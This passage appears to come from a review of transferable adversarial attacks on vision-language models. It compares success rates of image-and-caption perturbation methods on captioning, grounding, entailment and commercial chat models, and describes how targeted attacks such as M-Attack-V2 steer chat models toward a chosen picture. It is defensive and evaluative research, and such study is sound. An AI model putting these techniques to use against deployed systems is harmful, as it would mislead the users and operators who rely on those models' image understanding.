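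Another option is to compare the caption generated for the attacked image with the clean image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports the CLIP similarity between the two. This score does not depend on how people word their captions, and the perturbation cannot mislead CLIP because CLIP receives the clean image. However, CLIP's own mistakes still affect the score, for example when it confuses who is doing what to whom.

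### Grounding on ALBEF

For grounding, ALBEF builds a heat map of the parts of the picture that matter for the phrase, then uses it to rank the regions proposed by a detector. The table gives grounding accuracy as a percentage. RefCOCO+ has a validation split and two test splits, TestA for people and TestB for other objects.

| Attack (ALBEF → ALBEF for grounding) | Validation | TestA | TestB |
|---|---|---|---|
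| None | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |
| SGA | 50.56 | 57.42 | 40.66 |
| DRA | 49.70 | 56.32 | 40.54 |
| SA-AET | 47.44 | 53.27 | 38.58 |

The methods rank the same on RefCOCO+ as in captioning. DRA lowers accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points more than SGA does, and SA-AET lowers it by 2.1 to 4.2 points more than SGA. The validation split has 10,758 phrases, TestA has 5,726 and TestB has 4,889, which gives standard errors of 0.5 to 0.7 points per score. DRA's lead over SGA could therefore be chance, but SA-AET's is probably real.

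All three attacks do surprisingly little damage to grounding, given that the surrogate and the target are versions of the same model and the attacks succeed 99.9% of the time on ALBEF's own retrieval task. SGA removes only about 8 of 58 points on the validation split. One likely reason is that the retrieval attack changes a single vector that summarises the whole image, whereas grounding depends on information about each part of it. The detector's list also limits the damage, since even a random choice from a short list is sometimes right.

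It is unclear whether these scores were measured with altered phrases as well as altered images. Both papers describe the examples in the table as multimodal, but the captions of their example figures mention only attacked images. If the attack also changed the phrases, those changes caused part of the drop.

### Re-runs from CLIP surrogates

Ren and colleagues tested grounding and entailment under harder conditions. They made the examples on the two versions of CLIP, used a bound of 2/255, and passed the altered image and the altered text together to ALBEF and TCL. They count an entailment attack as a success if the model's answer changes. They count a grounding attack as a success if the regions ALBEF picks for the attacked pair and the clean pair share less than half of the area they cover together. The table gives success rates, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks.

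| Attack (from CLIP-ViT) | Entailment, ALBEF | Entailment, TCL | Grounding, validation | Grounding, TestA | Grounding, TestB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.97 | 33.32 | 54.92 | 50.00 | 61.08 |
| DRA | 32.70 | 33.77 | 55.12 | 49.56 | 61.01 |
| SA-AET | 33.17 | 34.02 | 55.04 | 49.63 | 61.61 |
| SimVLA | 38.97 | 38.67 | 56.93 | 52.83 | 61.61 |

SGA, DRA and SA-AET are within 0.7 points of one another in every column, and within 0.35 points when CLIP-CNN is the surrogate. The entailment test has about 2,000 pairs, so each rate has a standard error of about one point. With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate, SA-AET leads SGA by about four pairs on ALBEF and 14 on TCL. With CLIP-CNN, it trails SGA by about seven pairs on ALBEF.

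This matches the retrieval results from CLIP to the fused models at 2/255, where path sampling also gained almost nothing. An attacker with only a CLIP surrogate and a small bound would probably gain nothing from path sampling on these tasks either. This does not contradict SA-AET's lead in the tests by Jia and colleagues, because the surrogate, the bound and the treatment of the text differ.

In entailment, SimVLA leads the other three by about five to six points, or roughly 100 pairs. In grounding, it leads SGA by two to three points on the validation split and TestA, but by at most half a point on TestB. With CLIP-CNN as the surrogate, SimVLA has the lowest rate of the four on TestB, at 61.12%, compared with 61.24% for SGA.

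SimVLA's main advantage is its choice of words, and the grounding and entailment tests overstate the success of attacks that change words. If "a man rides a horse" becomes "a woman rides a horse", the right entailment answer for the photograph changes from supported to contradicted, but the test counts a model that correctly changes its answer as fooled. Similarly, if "man in red" becomes "dog in red", a grounding model should pick a different part of the picture. Ren and colleagues give no rates for altered text with clean images, so the share of success that comes from the images is unknown. If most of the success comes from the words, that would explain why SGA, DRA and SA-AET have nearly identical rates.

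### Universal perturbations

ETU, the attack that introduced ScMix, learns one pattern for all photographs. Zhang and colleagues learned the pattern on CLIP-ViT and Flickr30K with a bound of 12/255, then added it to MSCOCO photographs to test a BLIP captioner and to RefCOCO+ photographs to test ALBEF. They did not alter the text in either test.

| Version of the attack | Captioning, CIDEr | Grounding, validation | Grounding, TestA | Grounding, TestB |
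|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 131.4 | 51.2 | 56.7 | 44.8 |
| Basic universal attack | 118.1 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 42.6 |
| Basic + ScMix on the whole pattern | 119.4 | 49.2 | 53.1 | 42.5 |
| Basic + local reinforcement | 117.1 | 48.7 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| Full ETU (ScMix on enlarged pieces) | 114.8 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 41.7 |

The full attack lowers CIDEr by 16.6 points, and the basic attack alone lowers it by 13.3. Applying ScMix to the enlarged pieces of the pattern adds 2.3 points to the CIDEr drop from local reinforcement. Applying it to the whole pattern makes the basic attack slightly weaker in captioning and changes grounding by less than half a point. It also made little difference in retrieval on ALBEF and TCL. In grounding, ScMix on the pieces gains between 0.2 and 0.9 points, about the size of the sampling error.

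SGA's 41.9-point drop in CIDEr is much larger than ETU's, but the two are not comparable. SGA makes a new perturbation for each photograph, with ALBEF as the surrogate, while ETU applies one pattern made with CLIP to every photograph. The clean scores also differ, most of all in grounding, where ALBEF scores 51.2% in one paper and 58.46% in the other.

Later universal attacks may do more damage. *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much better transfer than earlier methods across several models and tasks, using new losses and an adaptive update rule. There is still little evidence about mixing itself outside retrieval. Zhang and colleagues compared ScMix with SGA's resizing only in retrieval, so we can't tell from their captioning and grounding results whether mixing beats resizing on those tasks.

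## Do the gains carry over to chat models?

A chat model, such as GPT-5 or Qwen2.5-VL, passes an image encoder's output to a large language model, which answers questions about the picture in free text. Researchers therefore have to decide which answers count as failures, and two groups that used different criteria got opposite results. Gao et al. and Jia et al., who proposed the path-sampling attacks, found that DRA and SA-AET beat SGA on all three chat models they tested. Ren et al. found that SGA beat both attacks on all nine chat models they tested.

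### Asking for a description

Gao and colleagues picked 100 Flickr30K photographs at random and attacked them on ALBEF at a bound of 16/255. They gave each chat model only the adversarial image and asked for a description. They used CLIP to rank the description against 100 unrelated texts, presumably by similarity to the original photograph, and counted the attack as successful if the description did not rank first. Jia and colleagues added SA-AET to the comparison.

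| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SGA | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| DRA | 16 | 22 | 15 |
| SA-AET | 18 | 24 | 16 |

Each percentage point is one image, and DRA leads SGA by ten images on GPT-4. On a paired test, that lead is significant at the 5% level if DRA also succeeded on at least one of the six images that SGA succeeded on. The nine-image lead on Qwen-VL is significant if the two attacks share at least two successes. Both conditions probably hold, but only by a small margin.

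On Claude 3, DRA's four-image lead over SGA cannot be statistically significant, no matter how many images both attacks broke. SA-AET's six-image lead over SGA would be significant only if SA-AET broke all 18 images that SGA broke. SA-AET leads DRA by one or two images on each model, which is no evidence of a difference.

Gao and colleagues also report results for SGA and DRA under stricter criteria. In ten of DRA's 16 successes on GPT-4, the description lost first place but stayed in the top five. Only four fell out of the top ten, compared with none for SGA.

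The scoring detects only large errors, because a description that calls a horse a cow would probably still fit the photograph better than 100 texts about other subjects. Without an attack, every description ranked first, which gives the test a baseline.

The large number of steps may have handicapped SGA. In the 50-step retrieval experiments, SGA transferred worse than it did after ten steps, while SA-AET improved or held steady. On chat models, Jia and colleagues used 100 steps of 0.5/255. Gao and colleagues report "a step size of 500", which is presumably the number of steps. Both papers give the same figures for SGA and DRA, so their tables are not independent measurements of those methods.

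The three chat models are old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Qwen-VL that August, and Claude 3 in March 2024. Yu and colleagues later tested captioning attacks crafted on ALBEF against BLIP-2, Qwen2-VL, Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Their DeBias-Attack, which subtracts part of the surrogate's gradient and does not sample an attack path, beat SA-AET on all five.

### Asking whether the image and caption match

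Ren and colleagues gave each chat model the adversarial image with its altered caption and asked whether the two matched. They told the model to overlook small differences and to answer "mismatch" only when the image lacked or contradicted something central to the caption. Each "mismatch" counted as a successful attack. They tested most models on 5,000 pairs made from Flickr30K using ALBEF, but tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on only the first 1,000 because of the cost.

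| Chat model | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.70 | 50.34 | 52.28 | 68.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60 | 51.12 | 51.38 | 70.58 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08 | 90.14 | 90.20 | 94.12 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 69.01 | 61.48 | 62.03 | 72.76 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 68.57 | 61.58 | 61.44 | 72.43 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 32.92 | 18.06 | 17.96 | 34.57 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 47.44 | 22.86 | 22.66 | 49.53 |
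| GPT-5.4 | 49.70 | 32.20 | 31.50 | 56.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03 | 19.57 | 19.24 | 45.16 |

SGA's lead of less than one point on LLaVA-Mistral-7B could be due to chance. On the other eight models, SGA leads DRA and SA-AET by about 7 to 25 points. Each of these leads would be more than three standard errors even if the five captions of each photograph were counted as one trial.

The models are much newer than those in the description test, with snapshots from April 2025 for the GPT-4.1 models to April 2026 for GPT-5.5. Ren and colleagues do not give a perturbation bound for this test, but their default is 2/255 with ten steps. They also do not report how often each model answers "mismatch" for a clean photograph with its original caption.

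### What the matching test measures

Like the entailment test, the matching test counts a model as fooled when it correctly rejects a false caption, so even a model that interprets every image correctly could score badly.

The results suggest that most of the answers depend on the captions. SA-AET's images transferred clearly better than DRA's in retrieval on TCL at 2/255, so the two attacks should also differ here if the images mattered. But their rates are within one point of each other on eight of the nine models and within two points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Both attacks use the same rule to choose the final caption.

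It is less clear why SGA's captions draw more "mismatch" answers. DRA and SA-AET choose words mainly for how badly they fit the clean photograph, which should produce more false captions than SGA's rule does. The size of the word change does not explain it either, since Ren and colleagues found that the average similarity between each original word and its replacement was 0.942 for SGA and 0.943 for both DRA and SA-AET. SGA also came out ahead on the adversarially trained versions of CLIP, where the image perturbation probably also mattered little. A good next step would be to count how many of each attack's captions are false.

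The differences between the chat models are also unclear without a rate for clean pairs. LLaVA-Mistral-7B answers "mismatch" to 90–94% of pairs under every attack, so it may be very good at spotting false captions or may reject almost everything. Ren and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5 series' lower "mismatch" rates that it is more robust than GPT-4.1. The GPT-5 models may equally have taken the instruction to overlook small differences more literally, or missed more false captions.

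A third test shows a similar pattern. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* reports how often adversarial image-caption pairs made on ALBEF succeeded against eight chat models. SA-AET's success rate was 14.30% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 48.20% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 60.26% on GPT-5 and 72.28% on Claude 4.5. SADCA, the paper's own attack, had a higher success rate on all eight models.

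GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 had the two highest rates for SA-AET. This may well be because they are the best at noticing a false caption, since it would be odd for the most capable models to be the easiest to fool with a perturbed image.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The description and matching tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the ranking:

| | Description test | Matching test |
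|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 images | 5,000 pairs, or 1,000 for two models |
| Perturbation bound | 16/255 | 2/255 by default |
| Steps | 100 (or 500) | 10 by default |
| Input to the chat model | altered image only | altered image and altered caption |
| Question | describe the picture | does the caption match? |
| Success | description does not rank first | model answers "mismatch" |
| Rate without an attack | 0% on all three models | not reported |

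The perturbation bound probably explains part of the disagreement, since SA-AET's lead over SGA in retrieval from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT was also much smaller at 2/255 than at 16/255. A smaller bound could remove path sampling's lead in the description test, but it could hardly turn that lead into the deficit of more than 20 points seen on GPT-5.5. The altered captions are a more likely cause of the reversal.

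The type of question may matter too, even when the attack changes only the image. *Grounding-Driven Attack* tests one attack on both captioning and question answering, and suggests that captioning often relies on information in individual patches, while question answering is more sensitive to how image regions line up with words. An attack that disturbs patches throughout the image could then work better on descriptions than on questions about one object.

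Only the description test is relevant to whether path sampling makes better adversarial images. Its results favor DRA and SA-AET over SGA on GPT-4 and Qwen-VL, but they come from a single set of 100 photographs. The matching test is larger and more recent, but it cannot separate the effect of the adversarial image from that of the altered caption. To separate them on the newer models, a test would need to show the models the adversarial images with the original captions, and the clean images with the altered captions.

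### Steering a chat model towards a chosen picture

Most recent work on chat models studies targeted attacks, which are harder than just causing an error. The attacker picks a target picture and perturbs a different photograph until chat models describe it as if it showed the target. These studies do not include SGA, DRA or SA-AET, so they do not directly test the retrieval methods, but they do show which kinds of gradient averaging help on current models.

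One such attack, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the attacked photograph and a random crop of the target picture at each step, then uses several surrogate encoders to move the first crop's embedding towards the second's. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that M-Attack's gradients were extremely unstable. When two crops of the attacked photograph shared less than 80% of their combined area, their gradients were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

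They attribute this mainly to the patch grid of Vision Transformers, because moving a crop by a few pixels changes the whole gradient. The gradient of ResNet-50, which has no such grid, stayed consistent when crops overlapped heavily. This fits earlier results from MAA and block shuffling, where much of the gain came from disturbing the image's alignment with the grid.

Their own attack, M-Attack-V2, makes four changes:

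- It averages the gradient over several crops of the attacked photograph at each step.
- It adds a few auxiliary images that resemble the target picture and moves the attacked photograph towards them as well.
- It carries gradients from earlier steps forward, a form of momentum.
- It uses surrogate encoders with a range of patch sizes.

Unlike Admix and ScMix, M-Attack-V2 leaves the attacked photograph unmixed and uses the extra images only to define the attack's goal. The earlier M-Attack varied the goal by heavily cropping the target picture, which can remove the object the attacker wants the chat model to describe.

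The case for averaging over crops is a more explicit version of the case for resizing. Zhao and colleagues write the gradient from one crop as μ + ξ, where μ is the average over all possible crops and ξ is the part peculiar to that crop. If ξ has variance σ² and the peculiar parts of two crops have an average correlation of ρ, then the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

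With ten crops and ρ = 0.2, for example, the bound is 0.28σ². Zhao and colleagues interpret the second term as a direction that the crops share, but μ already includes whatever they share on average. If the attacker draws the crops independently and keeps the goal fixed, the peculiar parts are uncorrelated and the variance is exactly σ²/K, so averaging removes more noise than the bound suggests.

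However, the theorem does not cover transfer. μ is the average gradient of the surrogates, and a steadier estimate of it helps on another model only if that model's gradient shares its direction.

### Results on current models

Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks at 16/255. In the main tests, the chat model GPT-6.1 Sol scored how closely each answer matched the target's meaning, and an attack counted as successful if the score passed 0.3. The table gives success rates as percentages, first on 100 image pairs and then on 1,000.

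| Chat model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 87 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 72 | 88 |

M-Attack-V2 leads by 10 to 29 points on all five models in the results on 1,000 pairs, which are better evidence than the noisy results on 100 pairs. On 100 pairs, the paper reports M-Attack-V2's rate on GPT-6 Luna as 58%, 72% and 76% in three places where the settings appear to be the same, and its rate on GPT-6 Astra as 60%, 68% and 69%.

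This noise also affects the ablations, which use 100 pairs. Removing the crop averaging lowered success by 14 points on GPT-6 Luna and 11 on GPT-6 Astra. Removing both the crop averaging and the auxiliary images lowered it by 26 and 19 points, respectively. The benefit of momentum is more doubtful, since removing it lowered success by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna but raised it by two on GPT-6 Astra.

M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 96–100% of pairs on GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed, and on 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. M-Attack already reached 93–98% on GPT-5, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI's later models were harder to steer, but M-Attack-V2 succeeded more often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (97%) than on Claude 3.7 (67%). GPT-4o judged the answers of the older models, so comparisons between generations are approximate.

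A 0.3 threshold is lenient. Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers contained every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture. With M-Attack-V2, this happened for 20% of pairs on GPT-6 Astra and 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol, at most about a third of the attack's headline rates.

Success falls quickly as the bound shrinks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44–51% of pairs on the three GPT-6 models at 8/255, and on 13–20% at 4/255. Causing any error is easier than steering a model towards a chosen picture, but it would still be surprising if images made on one surrogate at 2/255 accounted for SGA's 41% on GPT-5.5. This supports the view that captions decided the matching test.

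### The choice of surrogate encoders

To separate the effect of the method from that of the surrogates, Zhao and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 the same five surrogate models as a rival, MPCAttack. M-Attack-V2 led by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models. Adding two non-CLIP models to M-Attack-V2's own set of surrogates raised its success rate on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, so the method mattered more there than the two extra surrogates.

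An attack can still fail if its surrogates are a poor match for the target. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues used only two CLIP encoders at a time. Attacks made with a pair that used 14-pixel patches succeeded on 94% of pictures against GPT-4o and 92% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 6% against Claude 3.7. With a 32-pixel pair, the rates were 79%, 59% and 70%, respectively. The retrieval experiments almost always use a single surrogate, usually ALBEF, so their rankings may depend on how closely that model resembles the target's encoder.

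*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues instead that transfer is weak because earlier attacks use only the output of the surrogate's final layer and so overfit the surrogate. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) addresses this by aligning the attacked image with its target at several levels. When Zhao and colleagues re-ran SGHA-Attack, it succeeded on at most 4% of pairs on each of six commercial models.

That result is not a fair test of the idea. SGHA-Attack uses generated images as anchors, but these had not been released, so Zhao and colleagues used the official fallback, which substitutes the target image. They also averaged over three encoders, although the published code was written for one.

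### How much the scoring and the baselines matter

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how much a success rate depends on the threshold. It scores 1,000 pairs on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. With a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack's average success rate was 50%. In two other tables, which apparently use stricter thresholds, it fell to 22% and then 11%, although the average similarity score stayed at 0.39. On GPT-5 mini, the success rate fell from 24% to 3% and then 1%.

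The ranking of attacks also changes from paper to paper. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the newest results, on 1,000 pairs for each of three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its attack, IAU-FOA, averaged 66.7%, 21.5 points above MPCAttack, the strongest baseline on average. MPCAttack beat M-Attack-V2 on average in that paper, but Zhao and colleagues found M-Attack-V2 well ahead of MPCAttack on the GPT-6 models.

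The two papers tested different models, so both rankings may be right. But each paper's own attack came first, and a baseline's results can vary a lot between teams, as SGA's did in retrieval. IAU-FOA's lead over the better of the two baselines was 29 to 31 points on the GPT-5.6 models, but only 7 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10 on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Visibility and defences

These experiments allow changes of up to 16/255, eight times the usual bound in the matching test, and people sometimes notice them. Zhao and colleagues asked volunteers to label pictures as altered or clean. The volunteers recognised 42% of M-Attack-V2's images as altered at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. They were told to look for alterations, so an ordinary user would probably notice fewer.

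Compressing the image offers little protection. After JPEG compression, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of pairs on GPT-4o, 68% on Claude 3.7 and 82% on Gemini 2.5. A stronger defence, diffusion purification, adds noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. A light version lowered the success rates to 72%, 20% and 56%, and a heavy version to 6–8% on all three models. The heavy version nearly regenerates the image, so it may also remove details that the chat model needs to answer ordinary questions.
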